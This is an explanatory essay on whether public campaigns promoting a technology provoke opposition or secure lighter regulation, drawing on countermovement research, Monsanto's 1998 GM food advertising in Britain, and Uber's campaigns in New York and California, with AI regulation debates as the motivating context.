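# Techno-optimist advocacy, the opposition to it, and AI regulation

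## The two expectations and how to test them

Techno-optimist advocacy is the organized public promotion of a technology's benefits, usually with a demand for few restrictions on it. Companies, investors and governments all practise it. *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) describes an early American case. In 1946 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, began a $2 million campaign with magazine advertising, 13 field units around the country and an "Oil Progress Week" to teach communities what oil did for them.

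Artificial intelligence has since drawn advocacy of the same kind. Members of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022, want developers to build AI as fast as possible and oppose laws that would slow them. AI safety advocates campaign for rules to prevent severe harms from advanced AI. Much of the argument between the two groups is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some of the money in the dispute goes through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The dispute is also about pre-emption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025, for example, Congress was considering a bill to stop states from enforcing AI rules for ten years, according to *The coming AI backlash will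 shape future regulation* (2025), a commentary from the think tank Brookings.

Techno-optimist advocacy is commonly expected to have one of two effects. It might backfire by provoking a countermovement (a movement that forms or grows to oppose another movement's aims) and eventually stricter rules. Or it might work by building a permissive coalition, an alliance of firms, users, officials or voters that keeps rules light. The first outcome is usually called "backlash", a term people use loosely. Here it means a hostile reaction caused by the advocacy itself, not hostility that merely comes later.

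Both expectations treat public opinion, political organizing, and the law as one outcome, but the three can change separately. Voters can turn against a technology without anyone founding a group, groups can multiply while opinion stays the same, and a legislature can loosen the rules while either is happening.

### Why promotion might provoke opposition

The sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg gave the standard account of countermovements in 1996. They described a countermovement as a network of people and organizations that care about many of the same issues as the movement they oppose and compete with it for the attention of the state and the press. Countermovements tend to appear when the original movement shows signs of success, when its goals threaten some group's interests, and when the threatened group has political allies available.

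Suppose a trade association wins a bill that lets delivery drones fly low over houses. The bill is a sign of success, residents who hate the noise have an interest at stake, and their legislator may take up the complaint. Under the theory, a residents' group is then likely to form. If there are only advertisements promoting drones and no bill, the theory gives much less reason to expect such a group, because success is the trigger and publicity matters only to the extent that it signals success or helps bring it about.

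Industry also does not always move first. Brulle and Aronczyk use the same theory to explain business opposition to environmental law. US statutes of the 1960s and 1970s restricted the use of federal land, and western ranchers and miners responded with the protests known as the Sagebrush Rebellion. By the late 1980s activists had rebuilt that rebellion as the Wise Use movement, which by one estimate grew from 200 member groups in 1988 to more than 1,500 in 1995. A burst of techno-optimist advocacy may likewise be a response to earlier rules or safety campaigning, in which case it could not have caused the opposition.

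The evidence for the condition about allies is mixed. *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer 2004) reviews thirty years of research on how the political setting affects protest. One team had checked a hundred book-length studies of movements for any of four political openings, including allies in the elite and easier access to the political system. It found at least one opening in 59 of the studies, but agreement among the coders was poor. Other tests found that a group's resources explained more than political openings did, and several found that people protested because of threats.

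Meyer's more useful point is that the chance to mobilize and the chance to influence policy often come at different times. In his work on the US movement against nuclear weapons, activists reached the widest audiences when government policy was most hostile to them and the ordinary routes to influence looked closed, which is also when they were least likely to get what they wanted. If the same is true of technology, promoters who win light rules may well face a larger opposition afterward, but that opposition may not change the law for years.

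A separate argument for backfire concerns public attention. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper uses the term "quiet politics" for policy made while the public is paying little attention. Salience, in this literature, is how much an issue matters to the average voter compared with other issues. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2010) concludes that business power goes down as salience goes up.

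His evidence comes from corporate control, chiefly the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In all four countries, managers of large firms got the rules they favored, often despite substantial political opposition. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, explains that managers lobby well and that legislators and reporters defer to their expertise because hardly anyone else understands the subject. Managers also sit on the committees that draft the rules. In 1997, a Dutch committee chaired by a former chief executive and with no union members made forty recommendations on corporate governance. Companies essentially ignored them, and managers kept their defenses against takeovers, which they cared about most. These advantages fade once voters care about an issue, as they did about conflicts of interest at accounting firms after the energy company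 Enron collapsed.

If Culpepper is right, a loud campaign for a technology has a disadvantage that quiet lobbying does not, because it draws attention to a subject on which the campaigners benefited from inattention. This is an inference, because he studied takeover law, a very dull area of policy, and did not look at firms that set out to make their own issue famous.

Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000) comes closer to the visible case. Smith analyzed US lawmaking after the Second World War and found that business loses its legislative battles unless the public supports it. According to American Affairs' *Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying*, the study covered well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation and one of the country's biggest spenders on lobbying, had taken a position. The issues that unite business, such as tax rates,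 air pollution and product liability, also get the most press. Citizens learn enough to hold their representatives to account, and representatives who face both united businesses and informed voters tend to side with the voters.

This does not prove that unity or visibility causes defeat, because business closes ranks on issues that were already large and contested, and those are harder to win anyway. There is also evidence that public opinion has little influence on policy. According to American Affairs, Martin Gilens compared survey preferences on 1,779 issues with policy over the following four years and found that the wishes of average citizens had little or no effect, while those of affluent citizens had the largest. The two results may be compatible, since Gilens pooled every kind of issue and Smith looked at those on which business as a whole took sides. Still, Gilens's findings give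 reason to doubt that public hostility will turn into law by itself.

Many forecasts of an AI backlash rest on neither mechanism. The Brookings commentary predicts that politics will turn against AI companies, and cites a 2025 survey in which 72 percent of US adults had concerns about AI. But it attributes the turn to accumulating documented harms, such as privacy breaches, biased algorithms and security failures. It bases this pattern on the history of cars, television and the internet, without testing it. If the prediction comes true, it will show that harms lead to demands for regulation, but promotion could still have had no effect.

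### Why promotion might build support

The most obvious reason to expect promotion to work is that it recruits people who owe a job, an investment or a convenience to a technology. They have something to lose from strict rules, and campaigners can tell them so. Brulle and Aronczyk give the example of E. Bruce Harrison, a publicist who opened an environmental public relations firm in Washington in 1973. He brought contractors, corporations and labor unions together in the National Environmental Development Association. Over the next thirty years, it served as the umbrella for a series of coalitions, each working to tone down a particular federal bill. The unions were the most valuable members because a complaint about environmental rules sounds different coming from a worker than from a chemical company.

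Research on lobbying gives some support to this. American Affairs describes a study of nearly one hundred randomly chosen policy issues, in which Frank Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no relation between money and policy change. Those who did change policy usually had a coalition that included businesses, nonprofits and people in government. Some companies also have platform power, the political influence that comes from having many consumers who rely on their service.

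Promotion also gives officials arguments. A legislator who votes for light rules has to explain the vote, and others have already prepared and advertised explanations such as "jobs", "growth" and "keeping ahead of China". In Smith's account, business usually loses a visible fight against public opinion, but it can change that opinion in the years before the fight. He finds that corporations gain the most influence over legislation when they work with think tanks and similar bodies to shape what Americans believe government should do.

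Both results have occurred in Switzerland, where citizens vote directly on policy. Culpepper's later article, *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), recounts how a united business community lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay. But in the campaign over an inheritance tax, business associations argued that the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms, the press took up the argument, and opinion swung against the proposal. All of these votes were highly salient, with business on one side. High salience seems to make the outcome depend on whether business's argument persuades people, rather than ensuring that business loses.

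Finally, promoters can make opponents look extreme, for example by treating a request for safety tests as hostility to progress. This could frighten moderate officials away from the opponents, but it could also anger people with only mild doubts and give them a reason to organize. Much of the disagreement between the two expectations is about which of these effects is larger, and none of the work on business power above measures that.

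A campaign can also fail without backfiring. After Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) alarmed Americans about pesticides, the chemical industry ran a massive publicity effort to cast doubt on her findings. President Kennedy and several scientific bodies took up the issue anyway, the government eventually banned DDT, and a series of environmental laws followed. Brulle and Aronczyk attribute the industry's defeat to the strength of Carson's research. A claim of backlash would require that the industry's effort made the rules stricter than they would otherwise have been, and nothing in their account suggests that it did.

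### What researchers found when they looked

In *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, Laschever and Meyer (2021) tested whether each push by a movement produces an equal push back from its opponents, using the American fight over guns from 1945 to 2015. They combined news accounts, government records, opinion polls and data on the capacity of 26 gun control groups and 29 gun rights groups. Both sides grew during policy fights and after focusing events, the shocks that suddenly put an issue in the news. The gun rights side, which had steadier revenue and depended far less on moments of public attention, kept its growth for longer.

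A countermovement against a technology may therefore appear as expected and still not last. An industry has revenue in quiet years, while volunteers and small charities often do not, so a count of opposition groups taken at the peak of a controversy will overstate their strength. The gun study covers one issue in one country, so it cannot show that the richer side always outlasts the other, but it is enough to rule out assuming by default that both sides are equally durable.

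The most direct search for backlash in public opinion concerns gay rights, where commentators had warned for years that court victories would turn the public against gay people. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) defines opinion backlash as a large, negative and enduring shift in opinion in response to an event that threatens the status quo. The definition used here includes reactions by organizations as well as poll respondents, but it requires the same link between event and reaction.

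*Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2016) describes the team's main experiment in more detail. The team recruited 2,402 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one invented news story, assigned at random. The story was about a state court legalizing gay marriage, a legislature legalizing it, a gay pride parade or, for the control group, gun control. Everyone then answered questions about their warmth toward gay men and lesbians, their support for same-sex marriage and how much the issue mattered to them. The team found no backlash in any condition. They also found none when they looked separately at evangelical Christians and at people who favor social hierarchy.

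An invented story might be too weak a provocation, so the researchers also used a real event. In June 2013 the US Supreme Court issued two widely reported rulings in favor of same-sex marriage on a single day. In the following days, the researchers gave the control version of the survey to a new sample and compared the answers with those from before the rulings. Again they found no meaningful difference.

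A test within days can catch a sudden surge of anger but reveals little about resentment that builds over years. The team used large surveys to look for that, and they did not change the conclusion. Attitudes to gay people are also older and firmer than most people's attitudes to a new technology, so opinion on AI may be easier to push in either direction. Polls and experiments on AI itself are a separate body of evidence. A later article, *Elite Mobilization* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2020), lists studies that did find lower support for gay rights after court decisions. However, one of those decisions, *Bowers v. Hardwick*, went against gay rights, so a fall in support after it is hardly a backlash against progress.

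The same article offers an explanation for why so many observers saw a backlash that did not appear in surveys. In 2009 the Iowa Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on gay marriage, and in 2010 voters removed three of its justices. Newspapers called this a revolt by the public. But the campaign against the justices began only in August 2010, some sixteen months after the ruling, and was launched by a defeated candidate for governor. It received $990,851 in six contributions. Iowans gave 1 percent of this money according to the article's list of races, or about 18 percent according to its text, compared with almost 62 percent from in-state donors in similar contests elsewhere. Bishin and colleagues call this elite-led mobilization, in which leaders and donors who already opposed gay marriage found an occasion to rouse voters who already agreed with them.

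Only about 27 percent of Iowans shared the court's view at the time, so the justices could lose without anyone changing their mind. Similarly, when the public is uneasy about a technology from the start, organizers can turn existing doubts into votes, and the result will look to a newspaper reader just like a change in public opinion.

### The inference problem

Promotion, opposition and regulation often grow together because the technology is spreading. More users mean more money for promoters, more people with a grievance and more work for legislators. An invented example shows how this can mislead. Two similar countries, Northland and Southland, begin to adopt the same technology. Its makers run a large publicity campaign in Northland but none in Southland. Before and after the campaign, pollsters ask people in both countries whether they oppose the technology.

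| | Opposed before | Opposed after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northland (campaign) | 20% | 35% | +15 points |
| Southland (no campaign) | 20% | 35% | +15 points |

Opposition rises from 20 to 35 percent both in Northland, which had heavy advertising, and in Southland, which had none. A journalist in Northland reports the rise there as a backlash, but the estimate of the campaign's effect is the change in Northland minus the change in Southland, or (35 − 20) − (35 − 20) = 0. If opposition in Southland had reached only 27 percent, the estimate would be 15 − 7 = 8 points of backlash. If it had reached 40 percent, the estimate would be 15 − 20 = −5, which means that the campaign held opposition down even though it rose steeply in Northland after the advertising.

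The subtraction works only if Northland, without the campaign, would have moved as Southland did, and it might not have. Firms tend to advertise where they already expect trouble, so the trouble may be what prompted the campaign. An accident may also happen in only one of the two countries. Separately, Southlanders may have seen some of the campaign on Northland's television, in which case the comparison understates its effect.

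Culpepper's more recent work on scandals shows how much a single event can do. In the interview *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’*, he told Gultasli that US legislators proposed some 200 food hygiene laws between 1880 and 1900, all of which failed. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* then exposed the meatpackers in 1906, and federal regulation followed. Culpepper compares scandals to earthquakes that release pressure already present in public opinion, and says they produce laws only when reformers have a proposal ready. He also remarks that large majorities favor some regulation of AI, yet no meaningful regulation has come. That is more accurate for the US Congress than for the European Union.

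The choice of cases can mislead as badly as the missing comparison. Meyer warns movement scholars against starting from a mobilization and searching backward for whatever made it possible. Suppose companies run twenty campaigns for new technologies and organized opposition follows five of them. Someone who studies only those five will find promotion before opposition every time and will learn nothing from the fifteen campaigns that drew no organized opposition.

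### Questions for each case

Real cases rarely offer a comparison like Southland, so testing the two expectations usually means piecing together the available evidence. The same questions apply to a seed company in the 1990s and an AI developer now.

Testing these expectations requires knowing who promoted what, and how visibly. The public cannot have reacted to a campaign it never saw, although rival lobbyists may have. It also matters whether the promoters were praising a product, attacking a bill or financing a candidate, because people may resent the spending without objecting to the technology.

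Testing the two expectations requires comparing the opposition before the campaign with the opposition after it. Measuring opinion requires polls that asked the same question at both times. Measuring organization requires separate evidence on groups, staff and money, preferably from some years later as well. The reasons people gave for joining the opposition would also help. Complaints about the promoters would suggest backlash, while concerns about their water supply or jobs would suggest other causes.

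Bills introduced and speeches made are weak evidence of what became law, since most bills die. The relevant comparison is between the rule in force, after any veto, delay or repeal, and the rule that was in force or under serious discussion before the campaign.

The usual alternative explanations for the result are the spread of the technology itself, a scandal or accident, a change of government, a trade dispute, and opponents who had been organizing for years before the promoters arrived.

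## Monsanto's 1998 campaign for genetically modified food in Europe

In June 1998 Monsanto, an American chemicals and seed company, began a £1 million newspaper campaign to win Britons over to genetically modified (GM) food. Within eighteen months British supermarkets were competing to drop GM ingredients, and EU governments had stopped approving new GM crops. Opponents soon said the campaign had backfired, and the timing is consistent with that. But much of the opposition predated the first advertisement, and Monsanto's own pollster mostly blamed other things.

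### Before the advertisements

*The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for Parliament's science office, describes generally positive British press coverage of GM food and fairly high public support up to 1996. Cheese made with an enzyme from GM yeast went on sale in the early 1990s, and two supermarket chains introduced GM tomato paste in 1995–96. Retailers took care to label both products, and consumers responded relatively well to them.

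Two events in 1996 changed this. In March the health minister announced that beef from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", was the most likely source of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans. In the autumn American soybeans began arriving with GM and ordinary beans mixed together. The GM beans were Monsanto's Roundup Ready variety, which farmers can spray with the company's weedkiller Roundup without harming the crop. About 60 percent of the food on supermarket shelves contained soy, according to Marketing Week's *Monsanto tackles a sceptical public*. Monsanto insisted that nobody could keep the two kinds apart, which left retailers unable to tell customers what they were buying.

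Few people noticed the first protests, which came with the shipments of September 1996, according to The Independent's *Focus*. But retailers were angry, and by 1997 the press was too critical for Monsanto to ignore. The company hired the advertising agency Bartle Bogle Hegarty to find out whether a campaign would help. Monsanto knew that trying to reassure people might give them new fears, and an insider told Marketing Week that the company was "very sensitive to that issue".

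In 1997 the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller advised EuropaBio, the European biotechnology association, to stay out of public arguments about health and the environment, according to The Irish Times' *Genetic crop giants begin to feel the frost in Europe*. The firm thought companies could not win these arguments because people distrusted their profit motive, and that regulators and politicians should defend the products instead. This strategy resembles what Culpepper calls quiet politics.

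### The campaign and the complaints

Monsanto advertised anyway, running weekly advertisements in the broadsheet newspapers from June to August 1998, according to *Not science but PR* (Murcott, 1999). edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops* reports that the company wanted to reach the "upper socio-economic segment" of British society. *Selling a Revolution* (Holder, 1999), a talk by a campaigner against GM crops, attributes this choice to the influence these readers were thought to have on decision-makers.

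In full-page advertisements that were nearly all text, Monsanto called food biotechnology "a matter of opinions" and urged readers to hear all of them. At the foot of the page it gave contact details for critics, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. In one advertisement the company argued that worrying about future generations going hungry would not feed them, but food biotechnology would. Bruno (2022), in *Un caso di greenwashing ormai classico*, calls this an appeal to guilt and objects that Monsanto's main products had little to do with hunger. One was a hormone that made cows produce more milk, in a country that already had too much. A former Monsanto employee made a milder criticism, telling Reuters Events that the crops of the time helped farmers cut costs but offered shoppers no direct benefit.

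By late June the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates British advertising outside broadcasting, had received 12 complaints, according to FWi's *GMads complaints* (1998). The complainants included the Green Party, the organic farming body the Soil Association and the campaign group GeneWatch. The total eventually reached 81, which put Monsanto seventh on the list of most-criticized advertisements in the ASA's *Annual Report 1999*. The ASA concluded that Monsanto was entitled to its opinions but that some of its claims were misleading.

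Monsanto (1999) gave the details in a statement of August 11 that year. It counted 14 complaints, of which the ASA upheld four and rejected nine; the statement does not account for the other one. Two of the four were about wording that implied that more than 20 countries, including Britain, had approved Monsanto's GM potatoes and tomatoes. Monsanto had also claimed 20 years of safety testing when it could show evidence for 16, and had quoted academics without making clear that experts disagreed about whether gene technology merely extends traditional plant breeding. Monsanto apologized, though the ASA accepted that the company had enough evidence for its opinions on environmental benefits.

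The ruling was embarrassing, but it came fourteen months after the launch, so it cannot explain what happened to public opinion in 1998.

### What the leaked polls show

Stan Greenberg, who had polled for Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, was tracking British opinion for Monsanto. Greenpeace obtained his memo "The British Test", dated October 5, 1998, and newspapers reported its contents in November. The trade newspaper BioWorld published the fullest set of figures, without sample sizes.

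| Share of the British public | October 1997 | May 1998 | September 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find GM food unacceptable | 38% | not reported | 51% |
| Extremely negative about GM food | 20% | not reported | about 33% |
| Negative about the term "genetic modification" | 36% | 44% | 50% |

Sources differ on the first figure. FWi's *Public are against GM food, admits Monsanto study* (1998), which draws on The Independent, puts initial opposition at 35 percent, while BioWorld puts it at 38. BioWorld's figure is safer because BioWorld also gives the months of both surveys, but the increase is large either way.

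Only the last row has a reading from just before the advertisements, which makes it the most useful evidence. Dislike of the term rose by 8 points in the seven months before the campaign. At that pace it would have reached almost 49 percent by September, and it reached 50. That difference is far too small to detect in an ordinary opinion poll. Greenberg wrote that the decline "may have accelerated" in the latest period, and the data support little more than that. The polls provide no evidence that opinion would have leveled off that summer if Monsanto had stayed silent, though it might have.

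On June 8, just after the campaign's launch, Prince Charles published an attack on GM crops in the Daily Telegraph. In *Counter-spun*, a Guardian column published the next day, Monbiot (1998) treats the article as an answer to Monsanto's call for debate and says the strategy had "spectacularly" misfired. The Irish Times attributes the timing to luck. If Monbiot is right, the campaign provoked its most famous opponent, but neither newspaper gives evidence of what prompted the prince. In July activists pulled up GM crops, and the government's conservation agency, English Nature, called for a three-year halt to commercial planting. In August Arpad Pusztai, a food scientist, claimed on television that GM potatoes had damaged rats' immune systems. His institute suspended him for announcing results that no other scientists had reviewed.

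Greenberg blamed the BSE crisis in part. He wrote that it had made the public lose confidence in scientists, the government and food regulators, and that this confidence had not returned. He also thought that Monsanto had badly mismanaged the introduction of GM food. In late September his researchers interviewed senior staff at six large food retailers, including Tesco, Safeway and Marks & Spencer. The staff were resentful. In the comments that BioWorld printed, they complained that they had had no choice over GM ingredients and no chance to prepare their customers, but they did not mention the advertisements.

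Against the general trend, Greenberg found growing support for GM food among members of Parliament, civil servants and the "socio-economic elite", and 70 percent of the MPs surveyed reacted positively to it. Monsanto had paid to reach these people. If the advertisements had caused the hostility, it should have been greatest among those most likely to read them. This is some evidence against the view that the campaign caused a backlash, but it doesn't prove that the campaign worked, because private lobbying may have won over some of the MPs.

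The best evidence for a backfire is a remark about focus groups that Greenberg's firm had held earlier. Participants' support fell when the firm told them that British food safety agencies had approved the seed. A north London woman had said much the same in 1996, as quoted in the Sentience Institute's history of GM food: "The minute they tell you not to worry about something, you worry." So some reassuring messages probably did harm in Britain. This also counts against Burson-Marsteller's alternative, since regulators could not have defended the products well if mentioning regulators put people off.

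### The press storm of February 1999

GM food began to dominate the news only half a year after the advertisements ended. On February 12, 1999, the Guardian published a letter from about twenty scientists supporting Pusztai's work. For the next eight to ten days, GM food was the lead story in the national press and on television. The Daily Mail and the Independent on Sunday had launched open campaigns against it a few days earlier, and the leader of the opposition was demanding a moratorium, which Blair refused. Durant and Lindsey consider the issue's move into party politics crucial. Political reporters wrote far more of the news stories than science reporters.

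The evidence on BSE is suggestive. In January 1999, before the controversy intensified, a quarter of newspaper articles about GM food also mentioned BSE or a related term. This shows that journalists had BSE in mind, and perhaps that they expected readers to worry about it. Peter Melchett, who ran Greenpeace in Britain at the time, told Reuters Events that the BSE explanation was parochial, because people also opposed GM food in countries such as Japan where BSE had not been an issue. He also dismissed the advertising as a cause and said Greenpeace won because it was right, though he had an obvious interest in that answer.

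The campaign may have contributed to the storm indirectly. It tied GM food to a single foreign company that was easy to cast as a villain, and on February 28 The Observer published a leaked draft of the ASA's findings, in an article excerpted in GMWatch's *Monsanto's shameful record of false advertising*. Holder goes further and credits the "PR disaster" with turning GM food into a national debate. But Durant and Lindsey do not include the advertisements in their list of significant events of 1998.

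### Supermarkets, then governments

Retailers began dropping GM ingredients before governments changed the law. In April 1998, two months before the campaign, the frozen food chain Iceland announced that it would remove them from its own-label products. Most of the industry followed during 1999. A Greenpeace briefing, *Consumers, Food Producers and Retailers Say "No!" to Genetically Engineered Products*, lists an alliance of seven supermarket chains in five countries, formed to find GM-free supplies, and commitments from Kraft Jacobs Suchard and several Nestlé subsidiaries. FWi's *Sainsburys misled customers on GM* (1999) reports that in December, after complaints from two rival supermarkets, the ASA rebuked Sainsbury's for falsely claiming to have been the first major chain to ban GM ingredients from its own brand.

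The British government held out longer. It delayed commercial planting in October 1998 while its ministers continued to defend the technology, and in November 1999 it announced a three-year halt during farm-scale trials, according to the NZ Herald. EU labeling rules took effect in September 1998, but negotiators had been working on them for years, so the campaign did not cause them. The larger change came in June 1999, when a majority of EU environment ministers agreed to an informal halt on new approvals.

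In September 2003 the EU adopted permanent rules, Regulations 1829/2003 and 1830/2003. From April 2004 companies had to label food made from GM crops even if it contained no modified DNA, as with refined oil. They also had to keep records tracing GM products through the supply chain. Accidental traces of up to 0.9 percent of an ingredient were exempt if the EU had approved the crop. The halt on new approvals ended in May 2004, when the EU approved a GM sweet corn for import. By then Monsanto had effectively closed its European GM business.

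It is difficult to trace much of this law to a few weeks of British advertising. Austria and Luxembourg had already banned a GM maize made by another company, Novartis. France and Denmark then slowed approvals or planting, and the Greens entered government in Germany. The Irish Times describes British unease as "infectious", so the advertisements could have had some effect in other countries, but only if they had first added to that unease.

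### The same products in other countries

In the United States, Roundup Ready soybeans met little resistance. Farmers planted them on an estimated 51 percent of soybean acres in 1999, four years after their introduction, according to an analyst quoted in Chataway and Tait (2000), in *PITA*. Monsanto had launched them there without an advertising campaign and had fought mandatory labels, and Bruno argues that most Americans did not know they were eating GM food. The contrast with Britain, which had both advertising and hostility, is weak evidence that the advertising caused a backlash, because the two markets had diverged before any advertisement appeared. Monsanto advertised in Europe because it was already in trouble there. It had first used its American approach, with mixed shipments, no labels and no publicity, and by 1997 that had produced angry retailers and a hostile press.

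Comparisons within Europe are more informative, though they rest on Holder's account, and she was studying her opponents' methods. In the Netherlands, Monsanto's consultants started early and worked discreetly, and public debate stayed muted. Dutch ministry officials visited St. Louis in 1995, a year before the soybeans arrived. Journalists attended a workshop on the soybeans six months before the arrival, in the hope that they would be bored with the story by then.

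In June 1998, the month Monsanto launched its campaign in Britain, Swiss voters rejected a ban on genetic engineering by two to one after a very public campaign. Farmers' unions, medical workers and patient groups argued against the ban and scientists took to the streets, while the companies, unlike Monsanto, stayed in the background. The coalition talked mainly about health, research and jobs, which are easier to defend than unlabeled soy. Mark Buckingham, later a UK spokesman for Monsanto, told Reuters Events that the company had been trying to deal with everyone on its own in 1999 and should have had partners such as farmers and scientists.

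## Uber and cryptocurrency: industries that won lighter rules

Uber's riders had chosen its service, whereas few British shoppers had chosen the Monsanto soybeans in their food. Uber could therefore appeal to its riders through their phones when New York's mayor tried to limit the company's growth in 2015. The mayor gave way in little more than a week. The cryptocurrency industry also won lighter rules, but largely by financing elections, with advertisements that seldom mentioned cryptocurrency. Both industries have since suffered defeats, which help show what their earlier victories depended on.

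### How platform power works

Large companies usually prefer to negotiate regulation privately with officials. Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, try to explain why some technology companies fight publicly instead. Their answer is platform power, which starts with consumers' reliance on a company. Customers of a regulated electricity company depend on it but don't love it, and they want the state to hold down its prices. People love Lego but can do without it. Amazon's customers both like the service and rely on it in their daily lives, so they tend to side with the company against rules that threaten it.

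When a city proposes such a rule, Uber mobilizes its customers to oppose it. The company often added a tab to its app that let riders object to the city government by pressing a button. Individual riders have little reason to organize on their own, so Uber used the tab to organize them. The tab also let Uber control the message that officials received from "the public". In 2017 Uber's terms and conditions allowed it to use customers' information to tell them about elections and ballot measures.

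Officials may also defer to companies without any campaign or lobbying, because they expect interference to anger constituents. This differs from deferring to a manufacturer that threatens to close a factory, since Google and Facebook employ relatively few people and no one expects them to stop investing in their platforms. Such deference is hard to observe because, when no bill is introduced, it is hard to tell whether legislators were afraid to introduce one or nobody wanted one.

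Culpepper and Thelen expect the alliance to break down when a company's interests visibly conflict with its users', or when events make users think of themselves as citizens rather than just consumers. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed that American and British agencies were collecting data through Google, Facebook and other companies. The European Parliament was already drafting a privacy law, the GDPR, which had drawn heavy lobbying but little public attention. Public outrage at the revelations helped make it significantly stricter. After the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, 56 percent of Americans in one poll named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least, followed by Google with 5 percent. California soon passed a sweeping online privacy law within a week of its being drafted.

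Even without a scandal, opponents can also change how people see an issue. In Denmark, taxi companies accused Uber's drivers of widespread tax evasion. The country's largest union, 3F, commissioned comic videos about "Poul Uberman", an Uber enthusiast whose colleagues and mother-in-law tell him that the service is undermining the welfare state. The videos drew more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber lost the political fight.

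Platform power also depends on who makes the decision. Most of Airbnb's customers in New York live elsewhere and cannot vote there, but the tenants and hotel workers who opposed the company can. In India, Facebook spent $45 million promoting Free Basics, a free but restricted internet service. The telecommunications regulator complained that Facebook was turning a consultation into an "orchestrated opinion poll" and ruled against the service in 2016.

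Culpepper and Thelen selected these illustrations themselves, and they acknowledge that platform companies are too new for a systematic test. A summary from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government overstates their evidence by crediting them with data showing that parliaments challenge platforms less than regulators do. In the article, this is an expectation with a few examples. Culpepper and Thelen also doubt that angry users can restrain platforms for long, because people forget, and they expect courts and competition authorities to be a more durable check.

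### New York in 2015 and 2018

Mayor Bill de Blasio and the city council planned to cap the annual growth of companies like Uber at 1 percent, according to Kellogg School of Management's *Tusk Strategies' Campaign for Uber in New York City* (2016). De Blasio blamed the companies for worsening traffic. WNYC's *To Fight City Hall, Uber Plays to Race* (2015) reports that Uber had 2 million members in the city and was adding 25,000 a week, so its membership was growing by about 1.25 percent a week, more than the bill would have let the company grow in a year.

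Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app to show riders the waits it predicted under the proposed cap. A pop-up encouraged them to email the mayor's office, according to Digiday (2015). In television advertisements, the company argued that the cap would hurt people of color. On July 22, the day before the council was due to vote, Uber agreed to hand over ride data, make more cars accessible and contribute money to public transport, while the city agreed to set the cap aside during a four-month traffic study, according to Fox Business' *Despite truce, fallout from Uber deal keeps tensions high*. Lemire (2015), in *NYC strikes Uber deal*, noted that the city had backed off only "for now". Uber's New York manager, Mohrer (2015), in *Uber NYC Statement*, was pleased that new drivers could keep joining.

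Money, television advertising and a mayor sensitive to accusations of ignoring black and Latino residents might explain this more simply than platform power does. A year earlier, a well-financed group had run television advertisements in which black and Latino children said de Blasio was ignoring their needs by opposing the expansion of charter schools. He backed down then too, although that campaign had no app to draw on. Some of the same consultants worked for Uber in 2015 and followed the same plan.

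There is little sign that the campaign changed many minds. In a Quinnipiac poll taken just after the fight, de Blasio's approval was 44 percent, the same as in May. His disapproval rose from 40 percent to a record 44 percent, and Fortune (2015) concluded that he was "slipping", but the question was about his performance in general, not the cap.

In August 2018 the council froze most new licenses for ride-hailing vehicles for a year and authorized minimum pay for drivers. Uber had far more riders by then than in 2015, which suggests that platform power doesn't simply grow with the number of users. New Yorkers had also seen three more years of traffic, protests by drivers over their pay, and the suicides of several taxi drivers, some of them deep in debt, all of which gave them reasons to think about Uber as citizens, not just as riders. The 2015 deal was still very valuable to Uber because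 it gave the company three years to expand.

A study of US cities, which its author summarized for Marxist Sociology (2022), similarly found that driver protest and a history of strong regulation best predicted a tough response to Uber's illegal entry. Cities that Uber entered later also tended to respond more strongly, which the author attributes to learning, in particular from a report on assaults by drivers whom Uber had not screened as local rules required. By this account, officials reacted to the service's effects and to organized drivers, and there is no sign of resentment of Uber's publicity.

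Uber gained its original advantage without a campaign. Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, find that the company first disregarded the existing taxi rules and that officials later regulated it separately from taxis. Valdez (2022), in *The politics of Uber*, finds that platform companies often adapt to local rules while continuing to challenge them, as Uber did in New York, Madrid and Berlin. Its public victories are therefore a poor guide to how lightly cities regulated it overall.

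### Proposition 22

A 2019 California law made it much harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors, who lack most of the legal protections of employees. Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies responded with Proposition 22, a ballot measure that would keep their drivers as contractors but give them some benefits, including minimum earnings for time spent on jobs but not for time spent waiting between jobs. The companies spent roughly $200 million on the campaign, about ten times as much as their opponents, who were mostly labor unions. The measure passed in November 2020 with 58.6 percent of the vote.

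Shortly before the vote, Uber tried to win support by threatening to leave California, according to Good Authority. In an interview there, Thelen argued that such appeals work unusually well in the United States, where unions are weak and investors will fund years of losses and legal battles. Danish consumers are often union members, which makes them harder to set against drivers.

The result does not show how much of the majority came from riders' dependence on the service and how much from the spending. Some voters may also have supported the measure because it promised drivers benefits, not because they wanted lighter rules.

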